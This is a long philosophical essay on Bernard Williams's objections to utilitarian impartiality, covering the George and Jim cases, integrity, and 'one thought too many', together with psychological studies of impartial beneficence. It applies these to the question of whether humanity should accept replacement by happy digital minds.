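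Horror is also a poor guide to what should be done. Someone in agony may want everything to end, but we don't usually trust her judgment then. The observer could know how much pain there is without feeling it, as a health official can know that a disease kills 10,000 people a year without grieving 10,000 times. Williams replies that utilitarians recommend the model as a way to extend the sympathy we already feel, and an observer who feels nothing gives us no sympathy to extend. That seems fair against anyone who recommends the model on those grounds, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to reason instead.

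Counting happiness doesn't make the observer any safer for human beings, though. In the settlement that could run digital minds instead of supporting people, an observer who felt only suffering would want nobody there, while one who also felt happiness would want it filled with digital minds rather than people.

### Correcting for bias

Perhaps Williams makes the standpoint sound stranger than it is by treating it as one that people would have to occupy all the time. The New York Review of Books describes the "moral point of view" that he questioned as a thought experiment in which we set aside our own aims and commitments, consider everyone's circumstances impartially, and then decide what anyone in that situation should do. People can do this briefly and then return to their own commitments. A hiring committee might take the names off applications, but nobody thinks its members should give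 up favoring their friends in their private lives.

According to Watanabe's *Bernard Williams' Critique of Utilitarianism Reconsidered*, Nagel holds that we occupy both the personal and the impartial standpoint, and he objects to Williams that the impartial one is too important in ethical thought to reject. David Brink goes further and thinks the impartial standpoint should direct the personal one.

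Watanabe answers Brink that impartial value has to come from somewhere. Even utilitarians count things like pleasure and satisfied preferences, which matter in the first place to someone living a life. Watanabe replies to Nagel that utilitarians ask for a peculiar kind of impartiality. When a man realises he has been unfair to his stepson, or starts to care about strangers' children because he cares about his own, he extends a view he already has. A utilitarian instead derives every value, including the man's love for his children, from a single view that is nobody's in particular. Watanabe thinks it would make sense for a utilitarian to recommend universal benevolence simply as a further extension, but says this would no longer be the point of view of the universe.

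This helps explain why taking the names off the applications works. The committee already wants a good colleague, and the names get in the way. Something can be called a bias only if there is an aim it interferes with. Someone thinking about humanity's replacement can use the impartial standpoint in the same way. She may realise that, although she has always thought suffering matters, she has ignored the possible suffering of AI systems only because they don't have faces. But if someone tells her that wanting humanity to continue is also a bias, she can ask what it interferes with. If the answer is the greatest total of wellbeing, her wish is a bias only if she has already accepted that aim.

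### Criticism without the universe

Williams thought that our ordinary attitudes should be open to criticism. "Theory and prejudice are not the only possibilities for an intelligent agent," he writes in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He thought that one of the most effective ways to criticise a practice is to explain it, because people may find that it isn't what they took it to be. His examples in *The Human Prejudice* are racism and sexism. When people had to justify these, they cited the supposed intellectual and moral weakness of black people and women. Those claims were false, and people made them because they helped to sustain the system. We can see this without taking the point of view of the universe. In *The Morality of Common Sense*, Krishna (2014) reads Williams's work in ethics as a whole as an attempt to free our moral experience from distortions.

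Smyth suggests that looking at ourselves from outside might mean justifying one of our dispositions to an imagined person who lacks it but shares some of our others, rather than taking Sidgwick's standpoint. Anna could ask herself how she would defend her loyalty to a friend when speaking to someone who has never met that friend. Thirty years of friendship would mean nothing to this person, so she would have to appeal to something they both value, such as kindness. She could do the same for each of her attachments in turn, but not for all of them at once, because the imagined person would then share no values that she could appeal to.

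This sort of reflection can be uncomfortable too. Someone who wants human beings to stay in charge of the world may find that she mostly likes being in charge. Smyth argues that Williams underestimated the problem. If reflection can undermine the loyalty of Craig's subjects, it can also undermine the commitments Williams wanted to protect, and Smyth concludes that anyone who reflects will face some alienation of this kind. If so, a person can't reject the advice to accept replacement just because thinking about it estranges her from what she loves, since thinking hard about her life for her own reasons might have done the same.

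## Checking the claim against how people think and live

Williams's doubt is partly about what human beings are able to do, and psychologists have some evidence about this. They have asked people whether they agree with impartial principles, and how much money they would give up for a stranger. Such studies can show whether anyone gets near Sidgwick's standpoint and how rare such people are, but not that the rest of us ought to follow. Even if everybody were impartial, one could still ask what was wrong with favouring one's friends. Sidgwick could respond to a finding that nobody is impartial by pointing out that nobody is perfectly honest either.

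### Agreeing with impartiality

For years psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mainly through questions such as whether people would push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The people most willing to push tended to have more psychopathic traits, which is strange if utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) think such questions measure only one half of utilitarianism, *instrumental harm*, which is the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The questions miss the other half, *impartial beneficence*, which is equal concern for everyone's good, even when it requires personal sacrifice.

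To measure both, Kahane's team asked 960 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to rate 77 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Nine of the statements became the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The two attitudes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in this sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In both samples the average score for impartial beneficence was a little below the midpoint, and 16% of people scored 5 or more. Only 4 or 5% scored that high on the scale as a whole.

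Even the 16% probably overstates how many people share Sidgwick's view. Only one of the five statements on impartial beneficence says that people should care equally about everyone and not favour those close to them. Three others say that people should make sacrifices (a leg, a kidney, money they don't need), and the last says that failing to help is as bad as doing harm. A mother who gave those four a 6 and "strongly disagreed" with caring equally about everyone would still average 5. The statement about equal care also mentions only human beings, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a view about machines.

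People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to feel more sympathy for others and to identify more with humanity as a whole (correlation of 0.33 for each). They were no more likely than anyone else to enjoy hard thinking. This fits Watanabe's view that people extend concerns they already have better than de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view that people discover through reason that everyone's good counts equally. But enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as being good at it, and there may be a sound argument for a belief that most people reach in some other way.

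Among 81 moral philosophers, most of them graduate students, those who cared about everyone equally also tended to accept sacrificing some people for the rest (the correlation was 0.75). People outside philosophy who care about everyone equally usually don't draw that conclusion. Years spent in the subject made no difference, so philosophy may attract people who think this way rather than teach them to.

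### Giving to strangers

Agreeing with a statement costs nothing. A better test is *social discounting*, the tendency to give up less for people the less close we feel to them. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely recognise at number 100. They then make a series of choices between keeping money and letting a person on the list have some. The 2006 paper *Social Discounting* found that the amount people would forgo to give someone else $75 fell along a hyperbola. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, write the curve as

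*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

where *v* is the amount a person will give up, *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V*₀ is what she would give up if distance made no difference, and *k* measures how steeply her generosity falls. Suppose that *V*₀ is $80 and *k* is 0.06. She will give up about $75 for the first person on her list and $11 for the hundredth. Someone who took the point of view of the universe would have a *k* of zero, and would give up as much for the hundredth person as for the first.

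People who have given a kidney to a stranger are the obvious candidates for a low *k*. Vekaria and colleagues compared some of them with ordinary people in a 2017 study, which Kalenscher (2017) describes in a commentary. Donors valued a complete stranger's gain about as much as other people valued a good acquaintance's. Feeling closer to strangers doesn't seem to explain this, because when participants placed figures on a screen to show how close they felt to various people, donors put strangers as far away as everyone else did. Kalenscher points out that the money was imaginary, and that the donors presumably knew why the researchers were interested in them.

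Rhoads and colleagues later gave the task to 217 people who had done something unusually altruistic and 58 who hadn't. People who had donated a kidney to a stranger had a *k* about a quarter as large as the comparison group's. In the example above, that would raise the gift to the hundredth person from $11 to $32, still well short of the $79 for the first. Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone in particular also discounted less than the comparison group. Marrow donors and people who had risked their lives in rescues did not clearly differ from it, though the study included few rescuers.

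Ordinary people aren't simply selfish either. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose whether they or someone else would suffer the worse of two pains. They tended to take the worse pain themselves to spare the person closest to them, treated the fifth closest as their equal, and put themselves ahead of the forty-fifth. An impartial person would favour neither side, whoever the other person was, so from Sidgwick's standpoint it is also a mistake to suffer more so that one's wife suffers less.

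It is unclear whether people can learn to discount less. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, tried training people in loving-kindness meditation, a practice of wishing others well. The training made the choices feel harder but didn't make people more generous. That is only one kind of training, and the donors show that some people discount much less without it.

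### One's own children

Someone can be very generous to strangers without being indifferent between a stranger's child and her own. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the public. Both altruistic groups scored above the public on the Oxford scale's measure of impartial beneficence, and the effective altruists scored highest. But only the effective altruists attached less moral importance than the public to family loyalty, and the organ donors scored higher than both other groups on one of the study's two measures of group loyalty. The effective altruists' answers come closer to Sidgwick's view, though a questionnaire about values doesn't show how they treat their children.

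Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, went further than nearly anyone in trying to live impartially. He gave away almost all of his roughly $45 million fortune, then gave a kidney to a stranger over his wife's objections. In interviews quoted by AI Frontiers, he said that he "would not let many children die so my kids could live". Yet he kept the family house and enough money for ordinary expenses, though by his own reasoning that money could have saved other people's children.

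Peter Singer has praised both Kravinsky and the physician Paul Farmer, who called it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. Farmer was judging himself by Sidgwick's standard, or something close to it, but thinking of his love as a failure hadn't changed it. His case is difficult for both Williams and Sidgwick. Williams would have to admit that the standard meant something to Farmer and wasn't merely a philosopher's invention. Sidgwick would have told Farmer that loving her more was probably for the best, which is unlikely to be the reassurance he wanted.

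### What other people make of them

People may also think less of those who are impartial. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, tested this in four studies with 2,086 participants. In the first, 192 people read about a woman who had to choose between helping family and helping strangers. In one version, she could spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild houses after a flood. In the other, she could give prize money to her grandson, whose car needed fixing, or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Participants then rated her in several roles, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

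| Role | If she helped family | If she helped strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| President of the United States | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought her equally moral whichever she chose, so they didn't regard helping strangers as a fault, but they didn't want to be married to her if she did it. The difference for friends and spouses appeared again in the next two studies (953 and 485 participants), which also covered cases of harming one person to save many. Her advantage as president appeared in only one of them.

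Everett and colleagues found that people trusted an impartial partner with money as much as a partial one. In a game where the partner decided how much to return, people handed over about 18 of their 30 cents to either. But *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, which reports three experiments from 2025 with 1,378 participants, found that people cooperated less with an impartial person because they thought that person was colder. It is therefore unsettled whether impartiality makes strangers less likely to cooperate.

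These participants were judging people they would never meet. People close to an altruist seem less troubled. The evidence comes from *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, which studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger and the person closest to each of them. This is reassuring about kidney donors, but their partners didn't give up a kidney themselves, whereas the grandson in Everett's story is left with a broken car. Couples who had fallen out over the donation may also have been less willing to take part.

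The ratings for president don't clearly support impartiality about replacement, even though anyone deciding the future of humanity is acting more like a president than like a spouse. People who want a president to treat citizens alike don't usually want her to treat foreigners the same way. Everett's participants were also rating a woman who passed over her grandson, whereas a president who favoured replacement would be passing over the whole electorate.

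### The end of humanity

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they don't all think so for the reason that matters most from Sidgwick's standpoint. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom called extinction bad. It then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The question was whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

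If only the deaths matter, the first difference is greater, because in a world of eight billion people the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the larger one kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who also counts the good that later generations would have had will probably choose the second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. The table gives the share of participants who chose the second difference, counting only the large majority who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order. The British sample had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855, and each participant read one version.

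| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Few people think of the distant future unprompted, but most respond when told how good it would be. To that extent, they can reason as Sidgwick does about people who don't exist yet. People who named reducing such risks as their most important cause needed no prompting. Of the 28 in this group who read the version that doesn't mention the future and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 chose the second difference. The Americans in the first study were less sure of the premise about totals. When Schubert and colleagues asked them whether the world gets better if a happy person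 comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to "don't know".

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from new samples. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, with 579 people in all, 66 to 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 21 to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9% said it would be good. That last figure is near the top of Critch's range for AI developers who feel okay with causing extinction, but calling an outcome good is different from being willing to cause it.

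Neither team offered participants a future in which other minds take over. Someone who chose the second difference after reading about the wonderful future may have been thinking of the lost happiness or of the lost people, and contented machines could replace only the happiness. Researchers could find out which by adding a fourth outcome, in which everyone dies and happy machines live on.

The reasons people gave Coleman and colleagues don't settle it. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among those they endorsed most strongly. But machines might preserve the progress, and Shiller would count artificial children among the future generations. The respondents may never have thought about whether they would do the same.

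## Testing the recommendation against integrity: George and Jim

People who answer a survey about extinction judge an outcome without having to bring it about. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams describes two men who must decide what to do, and who can bring about the better outcome only by doing something that appals them.

### Two offers

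George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife has to go out to work to support them, they have trouble finding anyone to look after their small children, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue its work and the post will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. That is partly why he wants George to have it. George's wife, whom he loves deeply, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

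Jim is on a botanical expedition when he ends up by accident in the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty people up against a wall. After protests against the government, the captain picked these inhabitants at random and is about to kill them as a warning to others. Because Jim is an honoured foreign visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering anybody, and the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

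A utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. If George takes the job, his family has an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. If Jim shoots, one person dies instead of twenty, and that person would have died anyway. Williams thinks a utilitarian has to regard both answers as obviously right. Williams himself thinks the answer about George is wrong. He supposes the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, but denies that this is obvious, or that anyone could find it out by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

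Williams mentions other questions Jim might ask. One is how far his horror of killing people is really a horror of people getting killed, in which case it counts in favour of accepting the offer as well as against. Another is how much it matters that the people at risk are real and in front of him rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Williams leaves these questions open, adding that Jim is unlikely to have time for a considered decision and that it might not even be decent to make one. The second question matters a great deal for replacement. Someone might agree that Jim should shoot because nineteen people at the wall will otherwise die. But most of the minds that would benefit from humanity's replacement don't exist yet, and none of them will die if we refuse.

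People often try to escape the dilemma by doubting that the captain will keep his word. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams calls this kind of argument "a cop-out". If Jim shoots one captive and the captain then kills the rest, twenty people die, the same number as if Jim had refused. So if only the outcome matters, any chance that the captain is telling the truth is a reason to accept. Utilitarians who dislike their own answer can similarly argue that Jim would set a bad example, but it is hard to imagine anyone being in a position to follow it.

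### How Pedro gets to decide

Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters in the end is which states of affairs the world contains.
2. It therefore makes no difference in itself whether I bring about a bad state of affairs or fail to stop someone else from doing so.
3. What I ought to do therefore depends on what other people are set on doing.
4. I must therefore be ready to drop any project of my own whenever other people's projects tip the balance against it.
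5. But there are some projects that a person cannot see in this way.

The first step is consequentialism, and Williams uses the example of promises to show how one might reject it. Suppose that Clara has promised to help a friend move house, and that if she keeps her promise, three other people will break theirs. She may well think that a world in which people keep more of their promises is better. A consequentialist who thought so, and cared about nothing else, would tell her to break hers. But Clara can agree that such a world is better and still keep her promise, because it isn't her business to make other people keep theirs. Nor does she have to believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, since she could consistently break her promise to prevent a disaster.

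Williams calls the second step *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that if I am ever responsible for anything, I am just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do. He thinks it takes impartiality to an extreme. Many moralists hold that it makes no moral difference in itself whether a benefit goes to me or to someone else, and consequentialists add that it makes no difference whether I or someone else acts.

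On that view, the calculation would be the same if a landslide, rather than Pedro, were about to kill the twenty people and Jim could save nineteen of them only by killing the twentieth. Williams objects that this leaves out the most important fact about Pedro, which is that he has intentions of his own. By refusing, Jim would leave Pedro free to carry them out but wouldn't make him shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

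Other people's plans therefore determine what a utilitarian has to do. Jim must kill someone because the captain wants to kill twenty. George must work on weapons because his rival would work on them with more enthusiasm, and the more dangerous the rival is, the stronger George's duty becomes. (An engineer is in a similar position if she hears that a more reckless laboratory will build humanity's successors unless she does.)

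The last two steps concern what Williams calls *commitments*, the projects and attachments around which people build their lives. People can be committed to someone they love, a cause, their work or, as Williams includes, a life of danger. Utilitarians have good reason to want people to have projects other than maximising satisfaction, because if nobody wanted anything else there would be little to satisfy. They may also find that people committed to a cause or a marriage are happier and less likely to break down. But if George objects that the job goes against everything he has stood for, the utilitarian will reply that the calculation already includes the satisfaction he gets from opposing the weapons, and that this wasn't enough to change the result.

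Williams thinks this is a reasonable reply about many projects. A man who misses the opera because his neighbour needs a lift to hospital has no grounds for complaint. But Williams doesn't see how a man could regard the cause he has built his life around as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one", just because of what other people happen to be planning. Demanding that he step aside from it would cut him off from his actions and the convictions behind them. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", where integrity means something like wholeness.

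A master's thesis by Marshall (2025), *The Meaning of Integrity*, uses the example of ordering a meal to distinguish commitments from desires. A man who likes both schnitzel and carbonara can order either and lose nothing that matters, because he only wants a nice meal. But suppose he is a vegetarian because he cares about animals, and both dishes contain pork. Marshall says that if the man can tell himself he has already been a vegetarian all day and may as well have the schnitzel, he doesn't have the commitment.

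This is too strict. A vegetarian who gives in and eats meat one evening, and is ashamed the next morning, may care about animals as much as ever. People also set their commitments aside for good reasons, and Williams has to allow this, since he thinks Jim should probably shoot. Marshall allows it too, and discusses an example from an earlier essay by Williams, in which Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may think he had to do it, but his obligation to her was real all along, and he will feel terrible without thinking he should have chosen differently.

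The last step of the argument is more plausible if we take it to mean only that a commitment still has a claim on someone who has to act against it. But then a utilitarian can accept more of it. She can tell Jim to shoot and expect it to haunt him for the rest of his life, though she can't easily say that he has reason to be haunted, since she thinks he did exactly what he should have done.

### Guilt and squeamishness

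A utilitarian might try to include George's guilt in the calculation. If he would be wretched in the laboratory, perhaps his family would be no better off, and he should refuse the job on utilitarian grounds.

Williams has several answers. Suppose taking the job is for the best before anyone counts George's guilt. If he then feels guilty because he thinks he has done wrong, a utilitarian has to say he is mistaken. She could still count his misery, because misery is bad whatever causes it. But it is only one man's misery, and Jim's would weigh almost nothing against nineteen lives.

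A utilitarian who counts feelings of this kind may also have to endorse expelling a harmless minority. Williams imagines a society where most people are so prejudiced against a small racial minority that they hate even knowing it is there, though it does no harm. Suppose the minority has 10,000 members and the majority a million. If expulsion would lower each minority member's wellbeing by 50 units and spare everyone else one unit of discomfort, the loss is 500,000 units and the gain is 1,000,000. The utilitarian might reply that the prejudice would fade in time, but Williams assumes that efforts to change it would be slow and ineffective. She could instead refuse to count discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. That would protect the minority, but it would also exclude George's guilt and Jim's horror.

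A more basic difficulty is that George feels revulsion because he thinks the work is wrong. He doesn't regard the feeling as one of the job's drawbacks, like a long commute. If a juror is uneasy about finding a defendant guilty because she worries that he may be innocent, it won't help to tell her that she will lose only two nights' sleep over it. George may be mistaken, as the juror may be, but to find out he has to think about the weapons, not about how bad he will feel.

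Someone might also tell Jim that he is being squeamish. Williams admits that this charge is powerful and can unnerve even people who aren't utilitarians. It may rightly make Jim ask whether he seriously believes that shooting would be wrong. But it can't help him answer. To accept it, he would have to treat his horror as merely an unpleasant experience, and he has no reason to do that unless he has already decided that shooting would be right. Larry Page reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "sentimental nonsense", and that charge has the same weakness. People who already think that only total wellbeing matters may agree with him, but he gives nobody else a reason to.

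Williams thinks we should try to understand reactions like these before we ignore them or add them to the utilitarian sum. He notes that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives have no reason to care about Jim's. He doubts that a utilitarian could explain this difference.

### What kind of objection it is

Philosophers disagree about what the two stories are meant to show. Hare took them as counterexamples, where utilitarians give the wrong answer. But Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, so that can't be the main point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later remark that what readers hear in the stories isn't "a principle being dented by an intuition". Williams thinks the utilitarian answer about George is wrong, but a reader who would take the job can still follow the rest of the argument.

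Others read Williams as objecting to how much utilitarianism demands. *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality* describes a view of this sort, on which we don't always have to maximise the good because morality must leave room for the projects we value most. Samuel Scheffler also reads Williams this way, and would answer him by letting people give their own projects extra weight. As Marshall points out, this reading doesn't fit George very well. A utilitarian is asking him to accept a salary and make his children's lives easier, which is not a great sacrifice. Williams also says that we need some limit on our "apparently boundless obligation" to improve the world, but that this question doesn't bear directly on his two cases.

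On a third reading, the objection is about what it is to act. Williams says that utilitarians cannot "coherently describe the relations between a man's projects and his actions", and Łukomska's *Moralność wyalienowana* (2022) takes this relationship to be his main concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes furthest, arguing that if everyone had to give up every deep project except maximising utility, there would be no individual agents left, only one large collective agent like a nest of ants.

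This third reading fits the text best, but the encyclopedia overstates it. Zell Kravinsky gave away a fortune and a kidney because he believed in impartiality, and he seems to have had strong convictions. Williams himself describes maximising good outcomes as a utilitarian's project. His objection applies to people who also have other commitments, which is nearly everyone. A utilitarian expects them to give those commitments no further weight once the calculation is done.

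Marshall's version is more modest. He thinks the objection concerns how people deliberate, whatever they end up doing, and that the commitments in question are ethical judgements rather than private desires. The first claim seems right. The second fits George, who thinks the weapons are wrong, but not everything on Williams's list, since a mountaineer who lives for danger needn't think climbing is morally important.

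A utilitarian could also concede that nobody can fully accept utilitarianism and still have commitments in Williams's sense, because she would have to be willing to give up any of them. But the utilitarian could take this as a reason to have fewer commitments. A man who won't consider giving up his cause, however much it harms other people, isn't obviously someone to admire. Williams could answer that George has considered the job and still can't see his opposition to the weapons as something to give up for a better outcome. But the utilitarian is right that being deeply attached to something doesn't show that it justifies the harm to others.

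For someone who has spent her life keeping a language alive, it matters which reading is correct. If the objection were about demands, she could reject the advice to accept replacement only by showing that following it would be too demanding, and a utilitarian might offer to make the end of humanity gradual and comfortable. On the third reading, that offer doesn't answer her objection. She can reply that she wasn't asking for compensation and that nobody has yet told her why the language should stop mattering to her.

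### Keeping one's hands clean

Jim could refuse to shoot and say that, whatever Pedro does, at least he himself hasn't killed anyone. Many people would find this contemptible with twenty lives at stake. The philosopher Jonathan Glover describes such a person as possessive about his own virtue. Williams discusses the charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*.

Williams thinks the charge of self-indulgence is sometimes fair, but only when someone has a certain kind of motive. A man may do something reckless out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan. Only the second motive is self-indulgent, because he is thinking about himself when he should be thinking about her. In the same way, George may refuse the job because of what nerve gas does to people, or because he enjoys being the sort of chemist who refuses. A utilitarian can have the same fault.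 Williams's example is someone who abandons a person who depends on him in the name of the general welfare, but cares less about anyone's welfare than about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A person who recommends humanity's replacement could likewise be chiefly pleased with himself for rising above loyalty to his species.

Williams concludes that integrity isn't a motive, and that it may not be a virtue. People who have it act from whatever they care about most deeply, and they needn't think about their integrity to do so. If they did, they would be thinking about themselves. The thought "not through me" isn't a motive either, since anyone who says it must have some further reason for refusing. Some of these reasons, such as a fear of contamination, are suspect, but others, such as a hatred of killing, aren't.

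This defends George's character, but the people killed by his rival's weapons could complain that he had a chance to slow the work and didn't take it. The British philosopher John Harris took up this side of the argument within a year, in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974). A defender of negative responsibility might ask us to imagine a lifeguard who watches a man hold a child under water and could easily stop him. The lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying the drowning is the other man's project.

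Williams can agree. He says that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him "You could have prevented it", and that he couldn't reply that it was none of his business. But Williams denies that Jim would be *just as* responsible as if he had shot them all himself, and the lifeguard example doesn't show that he would be. The lifeguard also has an easier choice than Jim, because he can save the child without killing anyone.

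So we can be responsible for what we fail to prevent, but less responsible than we are for what we do. This blocks one part of the case for replacement. A consequentialist thinks that failing to create happy successors is as bad as destroying them, if the outcome is the same. Someone who takes the intermediate view can think that it would be terrible to destroy happy machines, but that she does much less wrong, or none at all, by never building them, because then there is no one she has failed to save.

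### The bigot's commitments

Suppose a registrar has built his life around keeping the races apart and refuses to marry an interracial couple. He has a commitment in Williams's sense, and holds it at least as deeply as George holds his. If it is absurd to demand that George step aside from his convictions, it seems just as absurd to demand it of the registrar.

Part of the trouble is that we normally use "integrity" as praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes an intuition that there are moral limits on what can count as acting with integrity, and says it isn't obvious how to fit this into a consistent theory. Miller, in *Integrity*, notes that philosophers have yet to agree on whether integrity is a matter of consistency, identity or meeting moral requirements. Williams's use of the word is closest to the identity sense, so he can't say that the registrar lacks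 integrity just for being a racist.

Williams can reply, however, that his complaint was about how utilitarians override people's convictions, and that he never meant integrity to make an act right. We can tell the registrar that there is nothing wrong with the marriage and that he has no good reason to prevent it, which addresses what he actually believes. A utilitarian who counts everyone's feelings has to tell him that his disgust was counted but the couple's happiness outweighed it. With enough registrars, the sum could come out the other way, as it did for the minority of 10,000. So the bigot is at least as much of a problem for the utilitarian as for Williams.

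Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, deals with the bigot differently. She thinks integrity is worth having only if it rests on sound moral beliefs, which rules out the registrar's. She argues that this makes things harder for Williams, because on any plausible account of our obligations, including his own, people with sound moral beliefs would have to accept that theirs are extremely demanding while many people are in desperate need and others could help them. A person's integrity therefore commits her to helping, so she can't appeal to it as a reason not to.

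*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, a reply to Ashford, disputes the step from a duty to rescue particular people to a duty to help humanity in general. I may have to pull a drowning man out of a river without having to spend my life searching for others. Even if Ashford is right about poverty, her argument gives little support to replacing humanity, because it starts from people who exist and need help. If digital minds existed and could suffer, we might have demanding obligations to them as well, but an obligation to relieve their suffering isn't an obligation to die out so that there can be more of them.

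Ashford's condition creates a difficulty for people who oppose replacement. If convictions have to be sound before they deserve this kind of respect, then someone who has built her life around humanity's future has to defend her conviction, not just point out that she has it. A utilitarian will tell her that she is biased towards her own species, much as the registrar is biased towards his own race. She then has to show how caring about humanity differs from racism. The depth of her commitment won't help, because the registrar's may be just as deep.

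## Testing it against love: one thought too many

Love for a particular person is harder to dismiss than the registrar's commitment. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams asks whether a man who loves his wife should need to check that saving her life is morally permissible before he does it.

### The rescue

In an example from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried, a man's wife and a stranger are drowning, and he can save only one of them. Fried thinks he may save his wife, and wants to show that this isn't unfair to the stranger. As the philosopher Daniel Callcut explains it, both are in equal danger and there is no impartial reason to choose either, so the man may follow his own preference. It is also a matter of chance that his wife is in the water. The stranger's husband could just as easily have been on deck instead, so the stranger has no more reason to complain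 than if she had lost a lottery.

Williams objects to the reasoning, not to the conclusion that the man should save his wife. The wife might hope that her husband's motive, fully spelled out, would be that she is his wife. If Fried's argument is part of his motive, he also thinks that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams says that this gives the man "one thought too many". The extra thought makes the rescue conditional on a principle, and she might wonder what he would have done if the principle had not permitted it.

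Williams aimed the objection at Kantians as well as utilitarians. Kantians follow the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles that everybody could act on, and respect every person as a rational being whose worth nobody may trade against anything else. They don't add up wellbeing, and they can easily approve of a principle that lets people save their own husbands and wives. But if the man relies on that principle, he still has the extra thought that he is permitted to save his wife.

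A utilitarian husband needs a longer thought, because whether he may save his wife depends on which rescue would produce more total well-being. Suppose his wife can expect thirty more good years and the stranger thirty-one. If nothing else differs, he ought to save the stranger. His own grief would probably change the result, but it would then be part of the case for saving her.

### The hospital visitor

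Anna visited her friend in hospital out of loyalty. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, imagines a hospital visit from the patient's side. The patient is bored and restless after a long illness when Smith visits, as he has before. She thanks him for being a good friend. He protests that he is only doing his duty, or what he thinks will do the most good. She takes this for modesty until she realises that he means it, and that he came because nobody else needed cheering up more. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, Stocker concluded that one can't live by a utilitarian or Kantian theory and also have friendships.

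His argument is a dilemma. Suppose that, according to some theory, friendship is valuable because it makes people happy. If Smith visits for the sake of happiness in general, he isn't acting as a friend, and the patient doesn't get the friendship that was supposed to be valuable. If he visits for her sake, she gets a friend, but he isn't acting for the reason his theory gives. Stocker calls this split between values and motives "schizophrenia", in the popular sense of a divided mind.

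A theory can't escape the dilemma just by allowing people to favour their friends. If Smith followed the rule "Visit your own friends first", the patient would still be disappointed to learn that he had come because of it. But Stocker exaggerates when he doubts that anybody could live with such a split. On a wet evening Smith might drag himself to the hospital only because he had promised, and most patients would still think of him as a friend, as long as he didn't usually need a promise to make him visit.

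### On deck and at home

Perhaps the husband's extra thought is wrong only at the moment of rescue. A man who reviews his principles while his wife is drowning is a bad husband. *The Variety of Values*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of essays by the American philosopher Susan Wolf, reports that she finds this the most common reaction to Williams. People who react this way see nothing wrong with the man asking himself, at a calmer time, when people may put their families first.

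If Williams meant only this, moralists could tell the man to do his thinking beforehand. In an emergency, almost any thought can get in the way, including "that's my wife". But Williams was also asking about the man's motive *fully spelled out*, which includes whatever he is relying on, even if he doesn't think of it as he jumps. If he worked out earlier that he would be allowed to save her, and is relying on that now, the permission is still part of his motive.

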